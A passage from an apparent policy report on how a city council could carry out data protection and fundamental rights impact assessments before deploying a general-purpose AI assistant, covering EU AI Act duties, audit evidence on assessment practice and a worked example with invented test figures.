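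The council could do little of this without the supplier's help. The July amendment requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one, supply documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. But a supplier is exempt if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Any supplier can add this to its terms, and most presumably will. The council would then be legally responsible as the provider of a product it could not examine.

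For rankings, the Act therefore acts mainly as a deterrent, and probably a good one. A sensible council would either leave ranking to people or buy a recruitment tool from a company that accepts the provider's role, then carry out the FRIA itself as the deployer.

The personnel officer who asks without permission for the three strongest applicants is a harder case. One question that breaks the council's rules probably does not change the product's intended purpose. The Act does not specify how many such questions would change it, or whether it matters that a manager knew and did nothing. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 25, which could settle both points.

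### Mantelero's method

Article 27 lists what a FRIA must contain but does not explain how to rate harm to a right. Alessandro Mantelero, a law scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has published the best-known method. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out the main elements of a model template intended for use beyond the cases in Article 27. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) adapts the method for EU-funded research projects, with separate questionnaires for researchers and the people who review their projects. It is not official EU guidance.

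The assessor first describes the system, its context and the people it could affect, and identifies the rights at stake. For each right, the assessor then rates four things:

- the probability of harm;
- exposure, meaning how much of the affected group could suffer it;
- the gravity of the harm;
- the effort needed to overcome or reverse it.

Probability and exposure determine the likelihood, and gravity and effort determine the severity. The assessor reads the overall risk to that right from a grid, chooses measures to reduce it, and rates it again.

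The ratings use four levels, without numerical scores or averaging across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). Several small risks therefore cannot hide a grave risk to one right, which is a clear advantage over Barberá's averages. Catalonia's data protection authority has released a free desktop program that also rates four indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

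We can try the method on the council by rating a single right, protection from discrimination, for one use and then for the whole assistant.

| Indicator | Ranking applicants | The assistant as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Testable, for example with pairs of applications that differ only in the name | Depends on the task |
| Exposure | Very high, since every applicant gets a rank | No defined group |
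| Gravity | High, since a person may lose a job | Anything from an awkward phrase to a lost home |
| Effort to reverse | High, since rejected applicants rarely learn the reason | Anything from a phone call to a court case |

The council could act on the ranking column by testing pairs of applications before launch. It could also make mistakes easier to reverse by telling rejected applicants how to request a fresh review by a person. The other column has no usable entries. Assessing each right separately prevents averaging across rights, but the council would still be averaging across uses.

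If the council rated six rights on four indicators for each of its four groups of documents, it would need 96 ratings before safeguards and 96 after. Many would be obvious, so the work would be tedious but feasible. Uses outside the four groups would remain unrated.

Two other FRIA methods suit organisations that already know what the system is for. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) combines a questionnaire with a matrix and discusses generative AI, but applies the method to a single named system, LoanLens. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, from ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases and is aimed mainly at public authorities that use high-risk systems. The Dutch government's purchasing office did not already know what Copilot would be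 used for, and it suspended its own rights assessment of the product.

Council staff could still borrow one idea for the DPIA and rate the effort needed to reverse a harm separately from its gravity. This would help distinguish errors in appraisals from errors in routine letters.

### How organisations assess rights now

FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined how organisations deal with these risks in practice, using interviews with developers, sellers and users of AI in education, employment, migration, law enforcement and public benefits.

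*Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) reports FRA's finding that many organisations had no structured way of assessing risks to rights other than data protection and non-discrimination. They paid little attention to the presumption of innocence, fair trials, or people's ability to challenge a decision. Their safeguards were fragmented and relied heavily on human oversight, which may fail if staff trust the system too much or miss its errors. FRA concluded that self-assessments are often insufficient, partly because organisations lack knowledge and may do only the minimum.

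The interviews show what kinds of weakness exist but not how common they are, and FRA did the research before any FRIA was compulsory. Organisations may improve once they have a questionnaire to complete. But the reliance on human oversight should worry anyone deploying a general assistant, because an organisation can list "a member of staff checks every answer" as the safeguard whatever the assistant is used for.

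### Reusing the DPIA

The amended Article 27 encourages deployers to reuse their DPIAs, and much of the material transfers. The description of the system, the access controls and the oversight arrangements should be nearly the same in a DPIA and a FRIA. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* begins with one description of the data, the AI system and the organisations involved. It then has separate checks for whether the project needs a DPIA or a FRIA.

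Some parts of an FRIA have no direct equivalent in a DPIA. The council would have to state how often it will use the system, which groups the system could affect even if the council holds no data on them, and how people can complain about the result. In practice, it would also have to consider more rights, although the GDPR has always referred to people's "rights and freedoms" in general. A DPIA on ranking that covered only leaks and retention periods would be weak under either law.

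If organisations already think mainly about privacy and discrimination, as FRA found, a FRIA copied from an old DPIA will probably have this weakness too. Copying can also carry over a vague purpose. A council that pastes "helping staff with their work" into the first field of the FRIA has not described the process in which it will use the system.

### Guidance on the two laws together

The Commission and the EDPB are writing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. In their January 2026 opinion on the amendment, the EDPB and EDPS (the European Data Protection Supervisor) expected the guidelines later that year. Roccia's *A view from Brussels* reported around June that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of 2026. No draft seems to have appeared by early December, so a final version in 2026 looks very unlikely.

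The guidelines should cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They may allow one document to serve as both DPIA and FRIA. Roccia quotes Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, as saying that an organisation that needs a FRIA will most likely need a DPIA, but "the reverse isn't necessarily true". An organisation with a general assistant usually needs a DPIA but not a FRIA, so a combined form would help it only with its few high-risk uses.

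According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), a platform that identifies systemic risks under the Digital Services Act will probably need a DPIA too. The joint guidelines could usefully make a similar link between the systemic risks of AI models and DPIAs.

### What the largest developers must assess

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which covers the models behind the best-known assistants. Their developers must:

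- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model against theft and other security breaches.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. They do not depend on an intended use, so they apply where Article 27 does not.

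Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025. The July amendment removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by implementing act, on the grounds that they have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of compliance. The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate.

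The code's safety chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model has to assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include privacy and non-discrimination. A developer may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to fundamental rights and stop there, but it may not do so for the four named risks.

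The definition of systemic risk makes that conclusion easy to reach. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. One wrong sentence about one family clearly does not qualify. Even a bias against older applicants that appeared in thousands of employers' rankings might not qualify, because weaker models could well have the same bias, and it would then not be specific to the most advanced ones.

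Deployers receive very little of the resulting information. Signatories send their full reports on a model's risks to the AI Office. They publish a summary only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks, and can remove sensitive details. The Act requires developers to share technical documentation with companies that build the model into their own systems, which a council normally does not do. Some developers publish long safety reports on new models anyway. These are worth reading for their tests of accuracy and bias, but do not cover how the model performs on case notes.

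The code's rules on responsibility also concern the developer's own organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains four roles that a signatory must assign: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. People in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power. A customer that finds a problem has no role in this scheme unless the developer assigns it one.

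### Which assessment covers which risk

| Risk in the council's deployment | Council's DPIA | Council's FRIA | Developer's systemic risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reach files through old permissions | Yes | No | No |
| A letter contains wrong details about a resident | Yes, if the council tests letters | No | No |
| A summary of complaints or case notes omits something important | Yes, if the council lists the use | Only if the system is meant for a high-risk use, such as deciding on benefits | No |
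| Applicants get unfair rankings | Yes, if the council plans the use | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | Only if the developer judges the bias to be systemic |
| The model repeats personal data from its training | Partly, since the council cannot test for it properly | No | Only if the developer judges the leakage to be systemic |
| An attacker uses the model to break into the council's network | Only the council's own security | No | Yes |
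| A new model makes summaries worse | Only if the council notices and reviews its DPIA | Only where a FRIA already exists | The new model is assessed, but not for this task |
| Staff find a use that nobody listed | No | No | No |
| An error harms people without involving personal data | No | No | No |
| Many councils get the same error at once | No | No | Unlikely |

The DPIA has the most entries, and most of them depend on the council having listed or tested the use. The FRIA adds a second review of the high-risk uses, which a careful council would already have identified.

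No assessment reliably covers the last three risks. If nobody listed a use, the duties arise only after someone in the council notices it.

Errors that involve no personal data are easy to overlook because the people they affect do not appear in the files. Suppose the council asks the assistant to summarise 300 anonymous responses to a plan to close a library, and the summary leaves out the objections of disabled residents. The GDPR does not cover anonymous responses, and deciding whether to close a library is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. The council could voluntarily include such cases in its DPIA, and the extra work would be small because it has to test summaries anyway.

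A single council would struggle to recognise an error that many councils share. Each might see two or three summaries that omit a certain kind of objection and attribute them to chance. Only the supplier or the developer could see the pattern, and only if customers reported it. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so some of these errors might count. But the Act requires deployers to report serious incidents only for high-risk systems, so it does not require a council to report such an error in its general assistant.

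## Do impact assessments change what organisations do?

A council that wants an AI assistant could follow all the best advice on method and still learn nothing from its DPIA, because its own staff describe the product, rate the risks and decide whether those risks are acceptable. The council may also have signed the contract and announced the savings before its data protection officer starts work on the assessment. Any self-assessment has this problem, even one of a simple payroll check. Critics add that organisations publish few assessments, seldom consult the people affected, and show regulators only some of what they write.

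There is evidence on each of these points, though much of it is what organisations and privacy professionals report about themselves.

### How often organisations assess their AI systems

In 2024 the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 central government organisations to list the AI systems they were using or had tried in the past five years. They reported 433 systems, of which they were still using or testing 287, according to *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024). They said they had weighed the risks of 132 of these (46%), had not done so for 81, and did not know for the remaining 74. The share would be 72% if all 74 had been assessed, but an organisation that does not know whether an assessment exists is presumably not using it to manage the system.

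The organisations themselves put 30 systems in the AI Act's high-risk class. A third of the high-risk systems had no risk assessment either.

These figures do not measure compliance with Article 35, because some of the systems process no personal data and the auditors accepted any documented weighing of risks, including quick scans and business cases. Where organisations had weighed the risks, they had mostly done a DPIA. The auditors did not check the quality of the assessments.

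Several organisations said they would assess a system only when they put it into full use. One planned to use its pilot to find out how the AI would work and with which data, and to analyse the risks afterwards. But if a pilot involves high-risk processing of real people's data, the DPIA has to come first. Organisations that try out a general assistant will be especially tempted to run the pilot first, since that is the obvious way to learn what staff will do with it.

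Organisations also have a reason to underrate the risk of their systems, because a lower risk class under the AI Act brings fewer duties. Three of them classed their fingerprint-comparison systems as minimal, limited and high risk respectively, though different uses could explain some of the difference. According to the English summary of the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), only 5% of the 433 systems appeared in the government's public algorithm register.

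Later Dutch audits found similar problems. In January 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that central government had moved into the cloud without thoroughly considering the risks (*ICT and open data*). Two-thirds of the public cloud services lacked a proper risk assessment, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch government criticised over reliance on Microsoft cloud*. This matters for general-purpose AI because most office assistants run on such services. *Auditrapport ADR Douane WPG* (2026), a separate audit presented to parliament, found that Dutch Customs had not fully met the legal requirements for handling police data between 2021 and 2024, and that DPIAs were among the weak points.

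The problem also occurs outside the Netherlands. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the US tax agency has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

### What privacy professionals say about quality

These counts show whether an assessment exists but not how good it is. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra interviewed 26 lawyers, consultants, engineers and data protection officers from 17 countries between February and April 2025. Nineteen of the interviewees were from European countries. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own contacts and through other interviewees, so the group probably takes privacy more seriously than the average organisation does, and the study's percentages cannot be applied to organisations in general.

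Even so, the interviewees described a good deal of weak practice. Five said organisations mostly carry out the assessment as an afterthought, and one of them added that changes are harder by then. Twelve had no explicit standard for deciding whether an assessment was good enough. One pointed out that a good template can ensure that people enter all the required information, but not that it is correct. Six said organisations do not review assessments after completing them. Some interviewees checked whether the promised safeguards were in place, while others had little or no way of finding out.

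An organisation can also avoid the full assessment at the screening stage. A consultant in the United States warned against screening forms that only ask whether a project uses personal data, because the person filling in the form can answer no. Questions about specific items, such as names or biometric data, make that harder. The council's screening form would need similarly specific questions, because a manager could truthfully say that an assistant is "not designed to process personal data" and still connect it to every mailbox.

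The EDPB's new template may help with consistency, but probably not with these problems. Peter Craddock, a technology lawyer quoted by PPC Land, says it feels like a compliance document with little operational use. He notes that it lists the GDPR's principles without explaining what they mean in practice. *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment and After GDPR implementation* (2023) similarly concluded that earlier manuals and templates were useful mainly for demonstrating compliance.

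Seven of the 26 interviewees complained of weak enforcement, and several had seen no follow-up from regulators on their DPIAs. One wanted regulators to answer questions within a fixed and reasonable time. Regulators can pause the eight-week limit for prior consultation while they wait for information. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) found that Dutch overseers of AI have limited capacity and expertise, and that municipalities have limited oversight of their own AI systems.

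Researchers know much less about whether assessments reduce harm. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 45 studies of privacy impact assessments in practice. Only four were quantitative, and many of the qualitative ones had flaws in their methods.

### Who is asked, and who can read the result

The GDPR gives controllers considerable room to skip consulting data subjects and lets them keep their DPIAs private. Of the 21 people who discussed consultation in interviews with Wairimu and colleagues, 11 said that data subjects were rarely or never involved. Five said they did involve them, and interviewees mentioned surveys, questionnaires and focus groups as methods. The reasons for not consulting data subjects were mostly practical. A company may have millions of customers, the product may still be confidential, or the client may see no point.

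Six interviewees consulted the employee council. This is sensible for software that monitors staff, but it would give a misleading result for the local council's assistant. Employees will gain from using the assistant, while the families in the social care files bear the most serious risks and have no organised body that managers can consult.

Publication is also uncommon. Of the 21 who discussed it, ten said their assessments were not published and five said theirs were. One feared that too much detail would help attackers, and another gave out copies only on request.

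Since 2020, Canada has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a new automated system to make or support administrative decisions about people, and to publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system on one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as peer review and a final decision by a person. The scores make the published assessments easier to compare than DPIAs, and a department cannot simply decide to keep its result confidential.

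But a duty to publish works only for systems that someone has assessed. When Joanna Redden of Western University and her colleagues compiled a public register of automated tools in Canadian government in 2024, they listed about 300. Departments had published fewer than 20 assessments by then, so the public could learn about little of the government's AI use from them. This is not proof of widespread breaches, because many of the tools were older than the rule or played no part in decisions about people, and so did not need an assessment. A general assistant that officials use for drafting and summarising would usually fall outside the Canadian rule too.

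Publication rules also need enforcement. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the US Department of Homeland Security has not met even the current administration's minimal standards for disclosing its AI uses.

### What scholars expect from self-assessment

How damaging this evidence is depends on what an impact assessment is supposed to achieve, and scholars disagree about that.

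*Data Protection Impact Assessments: A Meta-Regulatory Approach* (Binns, 2017) describes the DPIA as supervised self-regulation. A controller knows its own systems far better than a regulator can, so the law leaves the controller to manage the risks and has the regulator check how well it does so. On this view, the controller's interest in the project is a known problem that supervision is meant to correct. The interviews weaken this position because they suggest that supervision is often missing, as it was when Snap launched My AI.

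Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri place more weight on what other people can learn from a DPIA. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* (2021), they argue that a DPIA can connect oversight of a whole system with the rights of each person it affects. A controller that has studied its system properly can explain how it works in general, how it treats particular groups, and how it reached a decision about one individual. They acknowledge shortcomings in DPIAs. Their proposal works best if controllers share what they find.

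The council could give only part of this explanation. It could tell residents how the assistant works, which files it can open, and how the uses the council has tested affect different groups. To explain an individual case, it would need a record that the assistant had helped write a particular letter or summary. Staff who paste text from a chat window into a document leave no such record in the resident's file.

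In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Andrew Selbst argues that any law requiring these assessments has to rely on firms' cooperation, because firms hold the relevant information. He expects them to use their discretion to protect their profits and limit their legal liability, so he doubts that assessments will do much in the short term to make firms reduce harm early in a project. But regulators and legislators can still learn from the documents how firms build and test their systems, even if many firms comply only in part. Over time, he thinks, the practice may also help change the industry's culture.

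Many of the professionals interviewed said that organisations focus on risks to themselves instead of risks to data subjects, roughly as Selbst predicts. His second point also has some support, since the ICO could compare five versions of Snap's DPIA and see what the company had failed to consider. However, policymakers can learn only from assessments they receive, and the Dutch organisations could not say, for a quarter of their systems, whether an assessment existed.

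### Assessments that changed or stopped a project

Some assessments do have an effect. A privacy adviser in the UK told Wairimu and colleagues that a project would be stopped if all of it turned out to be high-risk. Another interviewee, who heads privacy and AI governance in Poland, said they block activities whose risks are too high. Neither account identifies a project, so outsiders cannot check them, but the interviewees have no obvious reason to invent them.

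A Dutch interviewee uses umbrella DPIAs to negotiate with cloud providers. These negotiations have secured audit rights that let independent auditors check whether a provider keeps to the agreed retention periods. The best-documented changes also involved outside pressure. Microsoft published more about its data after the Dutch assessments of Copilot, and Snap revised its notice to users during the ICO's investigation. An internal officer who cannot withhold a large contract or issue an order is in a much weaker position.

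Sometimes an assessment changes only who accepts the risk. At one interviewee's company, senior managers formally accept any high risk that the team cannot reduce in time. At another, projects may go ahead before planned safeguards are in place. These procedures usefully make someone accountable, but the people affected face the same risk as before.

An organisation can also control risks without a DPIA. In May 2026 the Dutch auditors examined iTrechter, a police algorithm that searches data from number-plate cameras for patterns of suspicious behaviour. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* reports that the police had never done the DPIA that the law requires. But for each search profile, the police had to state a purpose and a justification and get a public prosecutor's approval, and no profile could run for more than a year. The auditors checked 48 risks and concluded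 that the police controlled most of them well or partly.

The missing DPIA still mattered, because a competent one should have raised three problems. The police had not adequately explained why they needed the data for some profiles. Their form had no question about whether they were allowed to use the data for that purpose. Their procedure also did not cover indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking pattern picks out one group more often than others. The procedure worked as well as it did because someone outside the team had to approve each use before it began, which many DPIAs do not require.

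The effect of DPIAs in general is hard to measure. Projects stopped by an assessment rarely leave a public document, so published DPIAs come mostly from projects that went ahead. The law also requires a DPIA for all high-risk processing, so there is no obvious comparison group of similar projects without one. Researchers could compare projects just above and just below the threshold of two criteria, or compare early and late versions of the same DPIA to see whether the design changed or only the wording. Both methods would require documents that organisations seldom release.

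Stopping a system is not always a success, either. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) notes that the Social Insurance Bank had stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets. Its staff then had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Assessments also take time. One organisation in the 2024 Dutch inventory complained that its developers spent so long on accountability tasks that the effect could be paralysing.

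### What gets worse with a general assistant

A DPIA has the most influence when the organisation still has a decision to make, such as whether to buy a system. An assistant added to existing office software may involve no purchase, project team or launch date. Organisations had bought 83 of the 287 current systems in the Dutch inventory from outside suppliers, and one organisation told the auditors there was now a real chance of bringing in AI without knowing it. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, adds that a customer whose files, procedures and staff skills all depend on one company's software may find it expensive to leave. An organisation in that position is likely to write its DPIA after the feature has appeared, already knowing that it will keep the software.

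The scope of the assessment also becomes harder to define. One interviewee described an email system "connected to 50 different processes", and an assistant that can read the email is connected to all of them.

Staff may also use unapproved tools. The Dutch inventory left out officials' use of chatbots through personal accounts, which may be the most common way of using a general assistant. If one in ten of the council's 2,000 staff made three work requests a day through a personal account, that would be 132,000 requests a year, with no contract to protect the data and no logs for the council to check.

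If a council decides against providing an AI assistant because of an honest DPIA, some staff will probably use a less protected one instead. The University of Twente gave existing use of such tools as a reason for offering Copilot. The argument is reasonable, but a council could use it to justify almost any product. Before relying on it, the council should find out how many staff use outside chatbots for work, for instance through an anonymous survey, and whether staff who join a pilot stop using them.

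Consultation is the part of an assessment that general-purpose AI weakens most. The company that checks its payroll knows which employees are affected and can ask them. The council cannot name in advance everyone its assistant may write about, because they could include any resident, as well as people who appear only in someone else's letter or in a clerk's question. It could consult organisations that already speak for some of them, such as tenants' associations or charities for children in care, but it would need to tell them about particular uses, such as AI summaries of a child's case notes.

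Publishing a DPIA is more valuable when it covers a general-purpose assistant, because thousands of organisations use the same few assistants, whereas few people outside a company would learn anything from the DPIA of its payroll check. A council that published its test results on housing letters would save other councils some of the work and give them figures to compare with their own.

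## What would a workable assessment before deployment need?

No regulator seems to have published a complete method for assessing a general assistant before launch, but regulators, standards bodies and public authorities have proposed most of the parts. The EDPB's draft template supplies the legal framework. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), usually called ISO/IEC 42005, is a voluntary standard from the two main international standards organisations. The third main source, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), is a free, non-binding method for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, including the UK, and is separate from the EU.

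These and other proposals contain eight elements that an organisation could combine:

| Element | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate layers for the model, the product and each family of uses | One rating covers requests with very different stakes | Keeping several documents consistent |
| A register of uses, backed by technical limits | The purpose is so broad that every use passes the necessity test | Useful tasks wait until someone has assessed them |
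| Tests on the organisation's own tasks | Ratings rest on guesses or the supplier's figures | Skilled staff time |
| A staged rollout with sampled review | Nobody knows how staff use the product | Slower benefits and some monitoring of staff |
| Events that force reassessment | The document describes an older product | Someone has to follow every change |
| Independent review | The people who want the project approve its risks | Fees or borrowed time |
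| Publication | Outsiders cannot check or reuse the work | Removing security details and answering questions |
| A condition for refusing or stopping | Nobody ever withdraws an approval | Keeping the old way of working available |

### Linked layers

The Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide body of data protection regulators, wants providers of generative AI to carry out an assessment at every stage of a system's life, including after a significant modification. Necz, a lawyer, suggests in *International*, a commentary on the assembly's resolution, that these assessments could be written as one document with several chapters or as a series of documents that refer to each other.

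An organisation using an assistant could divide its assessment into layers, with one for the model, one for the product and its contract, and one for each group of tasks with similar data and similar possible harm. CNIL already allows a controller with several purposes to adapt one general DPIA to each. ISO/IEC, in the final draft of its standard, also accepts an assessment of a single component, for example when only that component has changed.

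Software could help keep the layers consistent. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2024) divides the inputs to a DPIA into 18 items so that a program can reuse them in a fundamental rights assessment. Some items, such as transfers abroad and technical safeguards, belong to the product and are largely the same for every use. Others, such as the purpose, the people affected and any scoring of them, have to be entered again for each family.

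Vestland, a county in western Norway, where the GDPR also applies, has tried this division of work. Vestland fylkeskommune's *Vurdering av personvern i Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2025) is a general assessment with one checklist for the county and another for each of its units. The county examines Microsoft as a supplier. Each unit must specify what it will use Copilot for, what problem that solves, how often it will update its assessment and who is responsible for that.

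The county also has a useful answer to vague purposes. It treats Copilot as a tool that staff add to an existing task, so Copilot takes on that task's purpose and legal basis. For each task, the unit must ask whether it needs Copilot and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. Datatilsynet (2024), the Norwegian data protection authority, likewise expects each organisation to write a more specific DPIA based on its own data and tasks.

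The result in Vestland was mixed. The county decided it could not assess uses in personnel, management or teaching without more information from Microsoft, so it did not allow Copilot for them. It also admitted it was struggling to keep its assessments up to date. For example, it described one kind of indexing as new processing that starts when an organisation switches Copilot on, but noted elsewhere in the document that this indexing now runs whether or not Copilot is on.

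### A register with limits that work

ISO/IEC defines a "restricted use" as one constrained by laws, contracts or an organisation's own policies, and a "sensitive use" as one that can have a significant adverse impact on people. According to CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's guide to the standard, organisations should set criteria for recognising such uses and decide who must approve them.

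A practical approach is a register that marks each use as permitted, restricted to stated conditions, or forbidden, with a rule that staff must ask before trying anything else. The Danish state's DPIA comes close to this, with three named uses of Copilot and a list of exclusions. There seem to be no figures on how well Danish staff follow it.

An entry has to be precise enough for staff to notice when they have gone beyond it. Pandit and Rintamäki treat an AI system's intended purpose as a combination of its purpose, its capabilities and the domain in which it operates. A council could describe each entry the same way, for example as drafting letters (capability) that tell tenants when a repair will happen (purpose) in housing (domain). If an officer uses the assistant to explain why the council has refused a repair, the purpose has changed and the use needs a new entry.

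The register also needs technical limits. The EDPB lets a controller mark a safeguard as "implemented" only if it operates in the live system and there is evidence that it works. A ban published only on the staff intranet would not qualify. Blocking a folder is crude, but a tester can check it in minutes. A filter that recognises forbidden requests is more precise, but it may miss unusually worded requests or block harmless ones. Customers may also be unable to adjust the filter, as with Copilot's Workplace Harms filter.

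### Tests and stages

The EDPB asks controllers for evidence that the processing "demonstrably works as intended", and its template has a field for data quality thresholds. A test on the organisation's own tasks, with a pass mark, can supply both the evidence and a threshold. The organisation should set the pass mark before it sees any results, because a project team under pressure can find a reason to accept almost any score.

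Comparing an AI system with existing methods matters as much as scoring it. The Council of Europe's "zero questions", which help an organisation decide whether to use an AI system at all, include whether existing methods are better suited to the problem and how much risk the AI adds. A local council should therefore compare the assistant with its staff's present work, including their mistakes. If it demanded perfection, it might reject a tool that makes fewer errors than its staff do.

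The Council of Europe also counts gradual introduction as a safeguard, because an organisation can find and manage problems before they affect everyone. Norwegian public bodies have run several such pilots. Norges domstoler, the Norwegian court service, tried Copilot Chat in several courts and prepared risk analyses, DPIAs and guidelines alongside the trial. Users found it helpful for summarising, translating, writing and removing identifying details from text, but the version they tried struggled with long documents and several documents at once. These limits would matter to a social worker with six years of case notes, though newer versions may do better.

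The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) described the findings of its *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) as a snapshot from a small group of testers. According to DataEthics.eu's *Norwegian Report*, a summary of the findings, Copilot worked well for people who already understood the task but could be a challenge for others. A staff member's check is therefore only as good as their knowledge of the case. An organisation that pilots an assistant with its most experienced staff may overestimate how many errors everyone else will catch.

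### When to reassess and when to stop

ISO/IEC lists changes after which an organisation should consider a new assessment. They include changes in:

- the intended use or the users;
- the data, type, complexity or performance of the system;
- the environment in which it operates;
- laws, contracts and internal policies;
- the people it affects, and the places and sectors in which the organisation works.

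The organisation should do the new assessment before it makes the change. This is difficult when the supplier makes the change and leaves customers to opt out, as Vestland complained that Microsoft did.

One solution is to suspend a tool until its new functions have been assessed. According to NTNU's page about Copilot, the university made Copilot Chat unavailable to employees in Outlook, in the mobile app and on the web from 19 March 2026 until it had finished new privacy and security assessments. Students kept their access. The suspension may have led some employees to use outside chatbots, but the university avoided relying on an old assessment for the new functions.

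An organisation also has to be able to decide not to use the assistant. The EDPB gives several reasons for abandoning the processing, including unacceptable risks, a required test that the controller cannot pass, and advice from the data protection officer, the people affected or the regulator. The Council of Europe ranks responses to a possible harm in order of preference: avoid it, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position, and compensate them. It also lets organisations return to the zero questions once they know more about the harms.

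In the EDPB's template, "conditionally approved" means that the controller must meet the conditions before it starts. A condition such as "stop if the error rate doubles" applies only after launch, so the controller could record it in the monitoring plan and in the field for conditions that will end the processing. The controller also has to be able to carry on without the assistant, and DataEthics.eu put the need for an exit strategy in the headline of its summary of NTNU's report. If a housing office deletes its standard letters because the assistant can write new ones, it can no longer easily switch the assistant off.

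### Outside review and publication

According to CMS, ISO/IEC wants organisations to specify who signs off an assessment and when they need outside validation. Necz suggests external audits and red-teaming. The strongest evidence for outside approval comes from the Dutch police, where a public prosecutor had to approve each number-plate search profile.

A full audit would be too expensive for most councils, but two councils could review each other's assessments. The reviewer could focus on whether the pass mark was sensible, the test cases were typical and the results support the rating. Neighbouring councils may be reluctant to criticise each other, so each should publish the reviewer's comments with its replies.

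The EDPB says that publishing an assessment may be good practice if the controller leaves out sensitive security information, and its template asks whether the controller plans to publish. The results have been encouraging where public bodies have published their assessments. Microsoft improved its documentation after the Dutch published their findings on Copilot, and other authorities can build on the Danish and Vestland assessments.

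Publication could also help with errors that many organisations share. The Council of Europe asks assessors whether a system could cause wider harm when other systems with similar functions operate alongside it. A local council cannot answer that from its own files, but a researcher who compared the published test results of 20 councils might.

### The council's assessment from start to finish

The city council with 2,000 staff can now complete the assessment it could not finish earlier. The figures below are invented.

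The council begins with the model layer. It records the model's name and version, the developer's published tests, and unanswered questions, such as whether the model can repeat personal data from its training. Because that question is open, the council tells staff not to use any statement about a named person unless they can find it in the council's own files.

For the product layer, the council relies on a published umbrella DPIA for the data flows and checks its own contract and settings. It switches off web search and user feedback, limits how long it keeps logs, and corrects old file permissions.

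It then writes register entries for its families of uses. Ranking job applicants is forbidden. Two other entries look like this:

| | Letters about housing repairs | Summaries of a family's case notes for court |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Permitted for trained housing staff | Restricted: switched off until it passes a test |
| Purpose | Telling tenants when the council will do a repair | Giving the social worker a first summary to check |
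| Data | Repair records and contact details | That family's notes only |
| Technical limit | The assistant can search only the repairs folder | Social care folders are blocked |
| Human check | The officer compares names, dates and addresses with the record | The social worker compares the summary with the notes |
| Not covered | Refusals, rent arrears and complaints | Advice on where a child should live |
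| Responsible manager | Head of repairs | Head of children's services |

The case summaries need the most demanding test. The test uses sensitive data about real families, so the council first assesses that processing separately. It copies 100 closed cases to a protected test area, gives a few social workers access and sets a date for deleting the copies.

Experienced social workers mark 1,000 facts that mattered in court. They label 100 of these critical, such as an order that forbids a parent to contact a child. For each case, a colleague who doesn't know the family writes a summary by hand in the usual time. Another social worker, also new to the case, checks and corrects the assistant's summary. To pass, the corrected summaries must miss no more facts than the handwritten ones, and no more critical facts.

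| | Handwritten summaries | Assistant's summaries after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Facts missed, out of 1,000 | 60 | 35 |
| Critical facts missed, out of 100 | 1 | 4 |

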